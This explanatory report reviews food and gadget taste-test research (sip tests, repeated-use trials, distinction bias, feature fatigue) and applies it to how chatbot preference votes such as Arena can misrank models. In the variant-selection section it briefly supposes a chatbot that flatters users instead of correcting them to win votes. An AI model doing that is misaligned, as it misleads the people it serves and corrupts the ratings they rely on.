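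This may explain why a swallowed taste gave the same winner as a bowl. A single mouthful has almost no effect on fullness, but swallowing may prompt people to judge a yogurt as food they are going to eat, whereas spitting it out makes it easier to judge the flavour alone. If so, the wording of a sip test matters, because people asked "Which would you rather drink a can of?" are more likely to consider the whole can than people asked "Which tastes better?" However, tasters can only take account of effects they have learned to expect, and a new product may have others.

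### Measured liking and everyday eating

The yogurt experiments compared ratings with what people ate in a laboratory. *Three independent measures of sweet taste liking have weak and inconsistent associations* (Čad, van der Kruijssen and colleagues, 2025) examined a harder test, whether ratings predict what people eat in ordinary life. It studied 178 Dutch adults before they began the Sweet Tooth trial, a six-month experiment on sweet diets.

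The researchers measured liking for sweetness in three ways. Participants swallowed a mouthful of each of 30 samples, which were six products (lemonades, custards and cakes) at five levels of sweetness. They also rated 10 millilitres of a very strong sugar solution, and the researchers classed them as sweet likers, moderate likers or dislikers. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about sweet foods and habits, without tasting anything. To measure intake, the researchers asked what participants had eaten the previous day and how often they had eaten each of 162 foods over the past month.

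The measures of liking largely agreed. People who liked the sugar solution also preferred sweeter foods, choosing an average sweetness level of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who disliked it. But neither tasting test was significantly associated with either measure of how much sugar or sweet food people ate.

Only the questionnaire score was associated with intake. People who scored high on its sweet-food scale reported consuming 90 grams of sugars the previous day, compared with 77 grams for those who scored low. They also got 27% of their energy from sweet foods, compared with 23% for low scorers. The scale was not significantly associated with the one-month measure of intake. Čad and colleagues point out that the questionnaire includes items on behaviour, such as whether people sweeten their drinks, so it partly measures the intake it is supposed to predict. The study tested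 20 pairings of a liking score with an intake measure and found three significant associations, all between this scale and a single day's diet.

The study may have missed a weak link because people forget and under-report what they eat, one day is a poor sample of a diet, and nobody had validated the one-month questionnaire. Beverage and sweetener trade associations, which might welcome the finding, provided part of the funding, although the paper states that funders had no role in the analysis. Independent work has produced similar results. Čad and colleagues cite a study of 650 adults in which those who liked strong sugar solutions did not differ significantly in beverage intake from those who liked weaker ones. Shepherd (1988), in *Sensory influences on salt, sugar and fat intake*, listed four studies of sweetness preference and sugar intake, only one of which had found a significant association.

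These results are compatible with the yogurt correlations because the studies tested different predictions. Zandstra and colleagues asked which of five yogurts a given person would eat more of. Čad and colleagues asked whether people with a stronger liking for sweetness eat more sweet food than other people do. However much they like sweetness, people may avoid sugar for health reasons or eat cake because colleagues bring it to work. Shepherd argued that taste matters more in choosing between versions of one food than between different kinds of food, and companies usually run taste tests to compare versions.

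The Sweet Tooth results still matter for such companies because they show that two quick tests can agree closely and fail to predict what people do later. A company can check a new sip test against its old one to learn whether both measure the same reaction, but it needs records of later use to learn whether that reaction matters.

What people consume is an imperfect measure of how satisfied they are. Shepherd describes an experiment in which researchers changed the size of the holes in salt pots, and diners appeared to shake by habit instead of salting to taste. His group repeated it with about 2,500 people in a canteen, and the diners did not learn to adjust over ten days. If people keep eating food that is saltier or blander than they would choose, a taste test that fails to predict consumption may still have measured their preference correctly.

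The amount people consume is least informative for products they already like a great deal. Forde and de Graaf report that people eat more of a food the more they like it, but that the increase levels off when liking is high. Two popular colas could both be in that range. A sip test might then correctly identify which one people would choose from a shelf, but not which they would drink more of at home.

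## Trials of repeated use over weeks

A bowl of yogurt takes minutes to eat, but Dollard's claim was about products that people use at home, often for days or weeks. Over that time, people can like a product less out of boredom, because they have had it too often. They can also come to like it more through the repeated-exposure effect, as when someone who disliked their first black coffee learns to enjoy it. A sweet drink that wins on a sip will lose at home only if people tire of it faster than of its plainer rival, or grow fonder of the rival, by enough to overcome the sweet drink's early lead.

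### Two studies of sweetened tea

In *Influence of sweetness on the sensory-specific satiety and long-term acceptability of tea* (2007), the food scientists Chung and Vickers used a taste test to set two sugar levels for tea, an optimum and a lower one. One group then drank the optimally sweet tea for six weeks, and another drank the less sweet tea. Liking for the less sweet tea rose over that time, so a single tasting would have underestimated how much people could come to like it.

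Chung and Vickers also found that sensory-specific satiety, the fall in liking for a food within one sitting, did not predict the rise. If it had, a company could have run a one-day test instead of waiting six weeks.

Those drinkers could not choose their tea, but in *Long-term acceptability and choice of teas differing in sweetness* (2007), Chung and Vickers let 28 tea drinkers choose among six teas (three types, each at a low and an optimum level of sweetness). At the first session, people tasted and ranked all six. At each of 20 further sessions, they picked one, drank it, and rated how much they liked it, how tired of it they were and how satisfied they were with their choice.

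Over the 20 sessions, people came to like the less sweet tea more and grew more tired of the optimally sweet tea. Both changes are in the direction Dollard would have predicted, but people did not choose the less sweet teas any more often.

One explanation is that the sweeter teas stayed ahead by a smaller margin. People who got tired of one sweet tea could also switch to another type of sweet tea instead of a less sweet one. The ratings may exaggerate the change, because people rated only the tea they had picked. If those who disliked the less sweet teas stopped picking them, the average rating of those teas would rise even if nobody's opinion had changed.

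Chung and Vickers sorted the 28 tea drinkers into four groups: non-switchers, constant switchers, systematic switchers and "acquired-likers". First-session liking significantly predicted later choice for about half of them. The first taste may not have misled the other half, because twenty choices among six teas are too few to establish a modest correlation in one person, and no ranking could predict the choices of someone who wants a different tea every day.

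### Intensity, complexity and novelty

Weijzen's *Dynamics of Food Choice and Sensory Specific Satiety* (2008) draws on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's work to explain why people tire of some products sooner than others. Berlyne proposed that liking depends on a product's "arousal potential", which combines its intensity, complexity and novelty. In his theory, people like a moderate level best, and that level differs from person to person.

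Dember and Earl suggested in 1957 how experience might change a person's optimum, the level of arousal they like best. If a product is slightly above the optimum, repeated exposure raises the optimum and the product becomes more pleasant. A product below the optimum doesn't have this effect, so it becomes boring. The sensory scientist Köster concluded in 2003 that companies should launch products slightly more arousing than people initially prefer. By that reasoning, the winner of a first taste test may be the wrong product to launch, since it will become too dull once its novelty wears off.

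The evidence that complexity helps a product become better liked with repeated exposure is mixed but mostly favourable. Lévy, MacRae and Köster found in 2006 that liking for complex orange drinks rose with repeated exposure, while liking for simple ones did not. Porcherot and Issanchou found no such relation for flavoured crackers.

Intense products, unlike complex ones, seem to lose appeal with repeated use. Vickers and Holton reported in 1998 that people preferred weak tea to strong tea across 20 sessions, and Zandstra and colleagues confirmed in 2000 that liking for intense products falls quickly. These results are hard to reconcile with Berlyne's theory, which treats intensity and complexity as interchangeable sources of arousal. They fit better with the complaint about sweet colas, because extra sugar makes a drink more intense without necessarily making it more complex.

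Weijzen tested both traits in a trial with four snacks. Fifty-three people each ate a set portion of one snack every day for four days and as much as they wanted on the fifth, then did the same with the next snack. They rated pleasantness on a ten-point scale. The last column of the table shows the projected average trend from an initial tasting through the five days.

| Snack | Complexity | Intensity | Pleasantness at first tasting | Average change per session | Projected pleasantness on day five |
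|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy bar with chocolate and nuts | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.4 | −0.07 | 7.1 |
| Wholemeal biscuit with chocolate | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 | +0.10 | 6.0 |
| Tea biscuit | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | −0.19 | 4.4 |
| Plain chocolate | 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 | −0.14 | 4.5 |

The candy bar scored highest at the start and on day five, though its lead over the wholemeal biscuit shrank by almost half. The other three snacks began with similar scores and finished as much as 1.6 points apart, a difference that a quick test would have missed. Scores for the two more complex snacks held up best, as the theory predicts, but the four snacks also differed in flavour and texture, so complexity may not be the reason.

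People's initial pleasantness ratings still predicted how much of each snack they ate on the fifth day. The correlation was 0.65, close to the 0.62 that Zandstra and colleagues found for a swallowed taste of yogurt. As with the yogurts, the wide differences between the snacks probably raised the correlation.

Weijzen's other trial compared two products that were more alike. For 14 days, 66 people ate a daily cup of chicken soup at home. Half had a regular soup, and half had one with an added flavour that made it more intense and complex. On a nine-point scale, liking fell by 0.07 points a day for the regular soup and 0.05 for the flavoured one, or about 1 point and 0.7 points over the two weeks. The gap between them changed by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The comparison also favoured the flavoured soup, because Weijzen gave the regular one to all 17 people who disliked the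 added flavour.

Liking is more likely to rise with repeated use when a product is unfamiliar. Son, Hong and Kim, in *Effects of interval length between tasting sessions and sweetener level*, served 242 people an unfamiliar green tea drink over ten sessions, at one-day or three-day intervals. Liking rose overall, and it seemed to rise earlier and then hold steady when the drink was sweeter and the sessions were closer together. This is evidence against a general rule that liking for sweeter drinks falls with repeated use. Boredom may dominate only when a drink is already familiar.

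Inamdar and Vickers (2025), in *Determining the effect of gradual sugar reduction on liking of sweetened iced tea*, ran a 12-week trial in which one group's tea gradually became less sweet while the other's stayed the same. Liking fell equally in both groups, so people apparently tired of the tea regardless of the sugar. This gives some support to Dubow's view that Coca-Cola could have changed its recipe in small steps. The sweetness that people considered ideal did not change, even in the group that had been drinking less sugar. People can apparently come to like a less sweet tea, as they did in the six-week trial, without wanting less sugar in general.

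Researchers have tried several ways to predict boredom without a long trial, with little success. In both of Weijzen's trials, sensory-specific satiety was nearly unrelated to the later change in liking, with correlations of −0.05 for the soups and 0.20 for the snacks. Porcherot and Issanchou asked people to rate the same cracker 18 times in a row, but the results did not match those from people who ate the crackers at home. Moskowitz proposed asking people how interested they would be in a food if they had gone without it for a while, but neither Zandstra and colleagues nor Kahneman and Snell could validate the idea. One study of cheese biscuits did find that eating them to satiety affected liking over the following six days at home.

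### Testing at home without the weeks

To measure the effect of location alone, researchers have to keep the home test as short as the hall test.

*Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics* (Cheung, Kramer and colleagues, 2022) changed the tasting location and little else. In the study, 21 adults tasted sugar water and sweetened vanilla milk twice in a laboratory and twice at home, where an experimenter guided them by video call. The samples were 10 millilitres in both places. The sugar level that people liked best was virtually identical in the two settings.

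The same experiment also compared having people rate each sample with having them choose repeatedly between two samples until they settled on a favourite. The paired comparisons gave a slightly lower ideal sugar level than the ratings did. If choosing between two cups encouraged people to favour the sweeter one, the paired comparisons should have given a higher level.

People do seem to give food higher scores at home. Shi, Stelick and colleagues (2021), in *On the validity of longitudinal comparisons of central location consumer testing results*, gave 79 people the same three unlabelled snack bars in a laboratory and at home, at least a week apart. On a nine-point scale, the chocolate bar scored 0.46 points higher at home, while the scores for the honey and cinnamon bars did not change significantly. They then pooled 28 comparisons from published research and their own test, and found that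 home scores were 0.41 points higher on average.

The ranking changes only when some products gain more than others, as the chocolate bar did, and their initial scores were close enough. The pooled analysis compared average scores, so it doesn't show how often the winner changed. Boutrolle and colleagues, whose 2007 study is part of that analysis, found that the effect of testing at home depended on the type of product. Rankings of different kinds of food could therefore change, though companies usually compare versions of one food.

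Testing at home instead of in a laboratory does not always change liking scores. *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings* (Yoon, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) cites seven studies with generally higher scores at home, two with conflicting results and five with no significant effect. In the paper's own experiments, the two locations led to the same broad conclusions. In both, ratings differed significantly among four almond drinks but not among five vegan ramens.

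For the ramen, the number of samples mattered more than where people tasted them. How much people liked one ramen depended on whether they evaluated it by itself or alongside other ramens, and this effect was stronger in the laboratory. Laboratory tasters had all their samples in one session, while home tasters had no more than one a day. Dollard had complained about this feature of hall tests. But the effect did not appear with the almond drinks, which are closer to cola.

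The time of day may matter too. Lee and Lee (2021), in *Comparison of Home Use Tests with Differing Time and Order Controls*, found that people testing six snacks at home preferred to eat them in the evening, whereas hall tests usually run between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. People may also judge differently when they sit in a booth with a questionnaire. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, tasters found more faults with the bars' sweetness, texture and other details in the laboratory than at home, even though the questions were the same.

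A French thesis, *Measurement of consumers' liking for food*, identified two weaknesses of hall tests, the artificial setting and the tasters' lack of involvement in their answers. To address the second, it tried asking tasters whether they would swap the product they preferred for the one they liked less, with real products at stake. This takes one visit, like an ordinary hall test, but a taster who answers carelessly may go home with the crackers they like less.

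### Six months of sweeter or less sweet food

*The Sweet Tooth Trial*, by Čad, Mars and colleagues, tested whether sweet diets make people like sweetness more or less. Boredom with one sweet drink could turn people away from sweetness in general, but several public health agencies warn that regularly eating sweet food makes people want more of it.

Researchers randomly assigned 180 healthy Dutch adults to one of three diets for six months and supplied food and drink that provided about half of each person's daily energy. Sweet items made up 7%, 35% or 80% of the supplied food and drink, depending on the diet. To disguise the trial's purpose, they described it as a study of food colour, taste and texture, and only 9% of participants guessed the real purpose. Participants rated the same 30 samples of lemonade, custard and cake before the diets began, three times during the six months and twice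 afterwards.

The diets did not detectably change how much people liked any level of sweetness. Once the trial stopped supplying food, participants went back to eating about as much sweet food as they had before.

The diets differed less than the percentages suggest, because participants chose the rest of their food and could eat as much or as little of the supplied food as they wanted. The three groups reported getting 14%, 21% and 27% of their energy from sweet foods. The target for the last, "high" group was 40–45%, but its intake was close to the usual Dutch figure of about 28%. The group on the least sweet diet had got about 20% of its energy from sweet foods before the trial, so it cut that share by roughly 30%. The trial is good evidence that a cut of that size, kept up for six months, has little effect on how much people like sweetness, but it is weaker evidence about very sweet diets.

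People in all three groups did come to like the least sweet samples more. The diets can't have caused this, since the groups ate different amounts of sweet food. Repeated exposure is a plausible explanation, because everyone tasted the same samples at up to six visits. If that is the cause, the result resembles the rise in liking for less sweet tea, which also came from repeated exposure to a particular product.

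Čad, Appleton and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure*, reviewed this trial and two other European projects, which included year-long trials of low-calorie sweeteners. Neither the sweeteners nor the sweet diets changed how much people liked sweetness. The two other projects mostly studied people trying to lose weight, and one of the review's authors works for Cargill, which sells sweeteners. Even so, the results make it unlikely that drinking a sweet cola for a few weeks would put people off all sweet drinks. Someone who tires of it may simply want a different sweet drink, like the tea drinkers who could switch types without giving up sugar.

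### When the winner changes

The clearest preference reversal in a trial lasting weeks involved sports drinks. FoodNavigator's *Repeated exposures may offer better measure of consumer liking* (2011) reports that de Kock and her co-workers followed 128 people over two weeks of repeated exposure. At the second laboratory session, people had no significant preference among the drinks. By the third, their preference for the drinks they had initially favored had fallen, and their preference for the others had risen. The researchers concluded that the first taste test had not predicted preferences after repeated use.

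Chance probably does not explain the whole change. The early favourite in any test probably owes part of its lead to luck, so its lead tends to shrink when people taste the products again. But luck would not usually put the drinks that started behind clearly ahead. A steady drift in liking would explain both the tie at the second session and the new order at the third. However, the drinks were soured with different acids, so the experiment shows that a first taste can mislead, but not that it favours sweetness.

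Smaller changes are more common. When liking for sweeter and less sweet versions of a familiar drink changed by different amounts in these trials, the difference usually favored the less sweet version, as critics of sip tests predict, but seldom by enough to change what people chose. In Weijzen's trials, average liking for a product moved by up to about a point in one or two weeks, and the gap between two products changed by between 0.3 points for the similar chicken soups and about 1.5 for the most different snacks. A product that leads by two points after one taste will probably still lead two weeks later. A 52–48 split, like the one in the Pepsi Challenge, usually reflects a much smaller lead, which even a change as small as the one between the soups might reverse.

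## Experiments on choosing side by side and living with the choice

Boredom and familiarity take days or weeks to change what people like. A side-by-side comparison can mislead people sooner, because they notice differences that would barely affect them if they had only one of the options. Psychologists and marketing researchers have found signs of this with chocolates, but also with posters, video players and hotel stays.

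### Distinction bias

In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) describe a man choosing between two equally expensive pairs of loudspeakers. One pair suited his furniture and the other was ugly. A salesperson encouraged him to compare their sound in a soundproof room, where the ugly pair sounded slightly but noticeably better, and he bought it. At home, their look annoyed him so much that he put them in the basement.

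In the shop, the man compared the speakers side by side, which psychologists call joint evaluation, but at home he judged one pair by itself, which they call separate evaluation. He could still see that his speakers were ugly, but with no other pair to listen to, he could no longer hear the advantage that had decided his choice. People who compare options overestimate how much the difference between them will matter once they have only one, an error Hsee and Zhang call distinction bias.

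Their explanation is that people judging one thing alone can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good. So a difference between bad and good still matters after the comparison ends, but a difference between good and slightly better mostly stops mattering.

In one experiment, 249 American students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems. One group compared four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four other groups each considered a single figure.

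| Copies sold | Happiness when comparing all four figures | Happiness when considering only this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared all four sales figures expected to be 5.2 points happier with 240 sales than with 80. Among students who considered only one figure each, the difference was 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Comparing reduced the difference in expected happiness between no sales and 80, which was 1.7 points for students who saw all four figures and 5.0 for those who saw one.

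The bias disappeared when the researchers replaced the sales figures with a professor's grade for the book, from A to D. Students know how good a B is without seeing an A next to it. People who know a subject well may likewise be able to judge an answer about it without seeing another answer.

Hsee and Zhang ran a test with real experiences on 243 students in China. Some could choose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students did one of the two tasks without being given a choice or knowing about the alternative. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who wrote about a success rated the experience at 2.41 on average, while those who wrote about a failure rated it at −0.71, despite having the larger chocolate.

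Most choosers therefore picked the worse experience, and regret came within minutes rather than weeks. Of another 33 students asked which option would make people happier, 66% picked the failure and the larger chocolate, so the choosers were not knowingly giving up happiness for chocolate.

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 824 online participants. The poetry-book result held, but the word-list result did not. In the original word-list experiment, with 360 students, those who compared the reading tasks expected a list of 25 positive words to make them happier than a list of 10, but those who actually read the words were no happier with the longer list. Anvari and colleagues used a copy-and-paste task instead, and people who compared the tasks did not consistently overestimate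 the difference.

FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only this replication attempt and classes the outcome as mixed. Neither of the repeated experiments involved a choice, so the evidence that comparing options leads people to choose worse still comes from Hsee and Zhang's own work, which includes a similar result with pictures and noises.

Hsee and Zhang advise people to judge a product the way they will experience it. A speaker buyer should listen to one pair, write down an impression, have a cup of tea, and then listen to the other pair in a different room. They make an exception for choices where enjoyment is not the aim, so an admissions officer looking for the strongest students should compare applicants directly. The exception matters for chatbots because someone who reads two answers to a medical question may notice that they disagree, whereas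 a wrong answer read alone can look good.

If distinction bias affects chatbot votes, a slightly more detailed answer should win clearly when people compare two answers side by side, but people who see only that answer should be no more satisfied than people who see only the other.

### Feature fatigue

Buyers can also know about a drawback and still give it too little weight. *Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) reports three studies of digital audio and video players with different numbers of features. According to CBS News, each study had between 130 and 190 participants, all undergraduates.

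In the first study, people expected players with more features to do more but be harder to use, and they preferred them anyway, whether or not they had experience with such products. In the second, participants chose their own features, and most added a lot. In the third, participants judged players with few, some or many features before and after using one.

*Which Features Increase Customer Retention?* (Hamilton, Rust and Dev, 2017) describes an experiment comparing a video player with 21 features to one with seven. Before using a player, participants leaned towards the 21-feature model. After a series of tasks, those who had used that model were less satisfied than those who had used the seven-feature one, and less likely to say they would choose the same player again.

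*Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006), from the Robert H. Smith School of Business at the researchers' own university, reports that 66% of people preferred the model with the most features before use. In a later study, 56% preferred a simpler player after using one, which leaves 44% who still wanted the most complex model. If they were choosing among three models, the most complex one may still have been the most popular.

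Thompson and colleagues explain the change by saying that people give more weight to what a product can do before they use it, and more to how easy it is to use afterwards. Suppose a complex player scores 9 for capability and 4 for ease of use, while a simple one scores 6 and 7. A buyer who gives capability 60% of the weight rates the players at 7.0 and 6.4, and picks the complex one. If capability later gets only 40% of the weight, the same scores produce ratings of 6.0 and 6.6, and the buyer prefers the simple one.

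*Test-drive* (2007), a follow-up by Hamilton and Thompson, suggests why the weights change. It found that people think more concretely after using a product than after reading a description of it. An Arena voter, who has read the whole answer but usually hasn't acted on it, falls somewhere between the two.

Other researchers have confirmed the first half of the pattern. *Marketers Can Manage 'Feature Creep'*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes four experiments with 1,300 people. Participants expected smartphones and smart home systems with more features to be more useful but less user-friendly. The experiments measured only expectations, so they do not test whether satisfaction falls after use.

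The original studies are also weak evidence about weeks of ownership, because participants used a player for only one set of tasks. They had to learn a player with 21 features and had little time to benefit from them. After a month at home, they might have found the complex player easier to use, or they might have ignored most of its features.

Hamilton and colleagues asked frequent travellers to choose between hotels with different amenities. Adding free internet access raised a brand's predicted market share by 3% to 17%, while adding free bottled water or a fitness centre raised it by 3% at most. They then followed guests of a global hotel company for 18 months after a stay. Of the three amenities, bottled water had the largest effect on whether guests came back.

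Guests who drank the water may have differed from those who left it, and adjusting for their past visits cannot remove every difference. But two of the company's brands had introduced free water earlier. When the researchers compared those hotels with similar ones that had not, the financial return was very close to their model's prediction. In this case, people undervalued a feature when they chose quickly, whereas the shoppers for video players had overvalued one. Guests also overestimated how much they would use most of the 50 amenities in the survey.

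Companies can lose money by designing products only to win the first sale. Thompson and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that a company that also wants repeat sales should include fewer features than the number that maximizes initial sales, and that the best number falls as repeat sales become more important.

In a chatbot vote, feature fatigue would mean that people choose an answer with more options, sections and extras over a simpler one, then are less satisfied when they have to act on it.

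### Giving reasons before choosing

Asking people to explain a preference can change it. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment on this with 43 female students at the University of Virginia. Each student looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". One randomly chosen group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other answered questions about their studies and career plans. All the students then rated the posters and were unexpectedly offered one to take home, which they chose while the experimenter was out of the room.

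Of the students who had not given reasons, 20 of 21 (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had. About 25 days later, an experimenter who did not know which group each student was in phoned them and reached 40. The experimenter asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would want for it. Students who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied. If giving reasons had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

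Wilson and colleagues argue that the good points of the humorous posters were easier to put into words. Students wrote about twice as many reasons for liking those posters as for disliking them, and their ratings then closely followed those reasons. Once a student had her poster at home, she no longer analysed it, and her usual taste returned.

The experiment is good evidence that giving reasons changed what students chose, but weaker evidence for this account of their regret. Students who gave reasons and still took a painting were also somewhat less satisfied than painting owners in the other group, which this account does not predict. Only six of the students who answered the phone had given reasons and taken a humorous poster, too few to show whether they were responsible for the overall result.

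Two members of the team, Wilson and Schooler, had found a related effect with food in *Thinking too much* (1991). Forty-nine students rated strawberry jams, and the ratings of those who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts' ratings. This is weaker evidence of a bad choice than the phone calls, since a student may be happy with a jam that experts dislike.

Giving reasons for a choice does less harm when the features that matter are easy to name. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, and a computer program that either runs or crashes is similar. The effect on satisfaction seemed larger among students who had taken few art courses, but the study had so few students that the difference could be due to chance.

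The reasons people give after a choice may not describe the choice at all. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports an experiment in which supermarket shoppers compared two jams or two teas and picked one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers, let the shoppers sample their supposed choice again, and asked why they had picked it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and in the other cases they explained why they liked a product they had just rejected. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half of the switches.

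Based on this research, a chatbot site that asked voters to justify their choice before voting would probably see more votes for answers whose merits are easy to name, and less satisfaction with the winner weeks later.

### Predicting one's own taste

In two experiments reported in *Predicting a changing taste*, Kahneman and Snell (1992) asked people to predict how their liking for foods and pieces of music would change over repeated servings and listenings, and then had them try the foods and music repeatedly. The predicted changes had little or no relation to the actual changes. This suggests that asking people which product they expect to like after several weeks may not be a good substitute for a long trial.

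People who mispredict how their liking for two products will change can still correctly predict which one they will prefer, if they like one much more than the other. *Predicting Future Feelings* makes a similar point about life in general, that most predictions about feelings are reasonably accurate because people know that losing a job or failing an examination will feel bad. Hsee and Zhang also found that people predict such differences between good and bad fairly well.

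People also sometimes overestimate how soon they will tire of a product. *Is variety the spice of life?* describes shoppers who buy a week's supply of yogurt, adding some vanilla to their favourite strawberry for variety, and have vanilla left over at the end of the week. *Misremembered Forecasts* cites Kahneman and Snell for the related finding that people underestimate how far they will adapt to repeated samples of one product. So cola drinkers' predictions that they would soon tire of the sweeter drink are not good evidence that they will.

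If the same is true of chatbots, voters' predictions of how their opinion of a model will change over a month will be no more accurate than assuming that everyone's opinion changes by the same amount.

### The order of tasting

The order in which people taste products can decide which one they choose, even when the products are identical. Mantonakis and colleagues (2009), in *Order in Choice*, gave people two to five samples of the same wine, one after another, and asked them to pick their favourite. People tended to pick the first. In the longer sequences, tasters who knew a lot about wine also favoured the last.

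Varying the order, like swapping the letters on the cola cups, keeps this bias from favouring one product, but it makes the gap between products look smaller. Suppose one in ten chatbot voters always picks the answer on the left, and 60% of the rest prefer model A. If A appears on the left half the time, it gets 59% of the votes, and its measured lead falls from 70 rating points to 63. Model A still ranks first, but the site needs more votes to establish that.

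Arena shows both answers at once, but voters still have to read one first, and Arena has reported a bias towards the answer on the left in its converted direct chats. Having a model compete against itself would test for this effect directly. If voters favour the answer they read first, that answer should win more than half the votes.

### The phone-camera vote

In 2022, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee (MKBHD on YouTube) compared phone cameras through a public vote much like Arena's. According to 9to5Google, visitors to a website saw two photographs from unnamed phones and picked the better one. The site turned the votes into Elo ratings. iPhone in Canada's *Google Beats Apple in 2022 ‘Blind’ Smartphone Camera Challenge* (2022) reports that more than 600,000 people cast over 21.2 million votes, an average of about 35 each.

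Google's Pixel 6a had the highest average rating across standard, night and portrait photographs, just ahead of the company's flagship, the Pixel 7 Pro. Apple's iPhone 14 Pro came seventh. iClarified's *Google Pixel 6A Voted Best Smartphone Camera of 2022* noted that voters tended to choose brighter and more colourful pictures, so the most pleasing image won rather than the most accurate one.

This observation about the winning pictures did not measure the effect of brightness, because the phones differed in many other ways. Measuring it would require entering the same photograph at two brightness levels. People who enjoy a bright holiday picture today may also enjoy it just as much in ten years, even if its colors are inaccurate. The vote cannot show whether brightness appeals only at first, because the voters did not go on to use the phones.

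Brownlee repeated the vote in 2023 with 20 phones, and Google's took the top three places, as 9to5Google's *Pixel 7a, 8 Pro, and Fold sweep blind camera test* (2023) reported. The second win makes a fluke unlikely, but either better cameras or software that produces the look voters favour at a glance could explain both wins.

With so many votes, it is also easy to overlook how few photographs there were. In 2023, each phone took three pictures, all of Brownlee. Millions of votes can establish very precisely which of those pictures people prefer, but they are much weaker evidence of how the phones would photograph a landscape or a moving child. Arena has less of this problem because its voters ask their own questions.

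In a chatbot vote, the equivalent of brightness would be any feature that makes an answer win because it looks better at a glance. A site could test for this by entering the same text with and without headings and bold type.

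## A simple theory of when a first comparison misranks products

The experiments on food and gadgets suggest that a quick comparison usually finds the right winner when one product is much better, but can fail when the two are close. How close they must be for it to fail depends on how much of a product's early advantage is temporary. A two-part model, expressed in Arena's rating points, makes this precise.

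### Quality, appeal and the condition for a reversal

In the model, a product's strength in a first vote is its lasting quality plus its first-impression appeal. In a vote after long use, its strength is its lasting quality plus whatever fraction of that appeal remains.

Suppose product B has higher quality and product A has more appeal. A wins the first vote if its extra appeal is larger than B's extra quality. B wins later if the surviving part of that appeal is smaller than B's extra quality. A preference reversal therefore requires

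(surviving fraction × A's extra appeal) < B's extra quality < A's extra appeal

Suppose chatbot A has a quality of 1200 and an appeal of 60, while chatbot B has a quality of 1230 and no appeal. A wins at first because its appeal outweighs B's 30-point lead in quality, but B wins if less than half of that appeal remains.

| Appeal that survives | Strength of A | Strength of B | Predicted vote for A |
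|---|---|---|---|
| All (the first vote) | 1260 | 1230 | 54% |
| Half | 1230 | 1230 | 50% |
| None | 1200 | 1230 | 46% |

Only differences in appeal matter. If both models had 60 points of appeal, those points would cancel out and B would win from the start. Appeal also can't overcome a large gap in quality. If B's quality were 1300, it would win the first vote and every later one.

The first vote doesn't show how A's 1260 points divide into quality and appeal. A second vote after long use would show that A had lost 60 points relative to B, but any appeal that survived would be indistinguishable from quality. For practical purposes, that appeal would be quality, since people would still be enjoying it.

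On the current leaderboard, an extra 30 points of appeal could lift a model from outside the top ten into a tie for first. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, lists the top text model at 1,527 points for the week of 16–22 November, the seventh at 1,503 and the eighteenth at 1,490. The same 30 points would have changed the order much less in December 2023, when 201 points separated the first model from the sixteenth.

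### Picking the best of many variants

A company that builds several variants of a model can enter all of them in a vote and release the winner. Suppose the variants have the same lasting quality, but their appeal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points. The company is then choosing on appeal alone, and the more variants it tests, the more appealing the winner will tend to be.

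| Variants tested | Expected extra appeal of the winner | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 points | 0 |
| 10 | 23 points | 0 |
| 27 | 30 points | 0 |

The last row uses the number of private variants that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. In the example, a 30-point gain is enough to cancel B's advantage in quality, although a typical variant differs from the average by much less.

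The 15 points are an assumption. Singh and colleagues ran a small test of how much real variants differ. They entered two versions of one image-reading model on Arena, and the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. That 38-point gap is only slightly larger than chance could produce with so few votes, and it doesn't show whether the higher-scoring version had more quality or more appeal.

Variants usually differ in quality as well as appeal, so selection improves both. If quality varies independently of appeal with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 variants gains about 50 points in the vote, 32 from quality and 18 from appeal. The company has released a better model, but the vote exaggerates the improvement by more than half.

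Selection does more damage when increasing appeal lowers quality, as it might if a chatbot flatters people instead of correcting them. Suppose each extra point of appeal lowers quality by half a point. The highest-scoring of 27 variants then has 30 more points of appeal and 15 fewer of lasting quality, so its score rises by 15 points.

Arena's organisers dispute that testing many variants inflates scores by much. Part of any winning score is luck, and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This advantage shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The estimate is plausible, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would tend to finish about 14 points above their average. The organisers also point out that the much larger gains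 in a simulation by Singh and colleagues depend on how much the researchers assumed variants differ.

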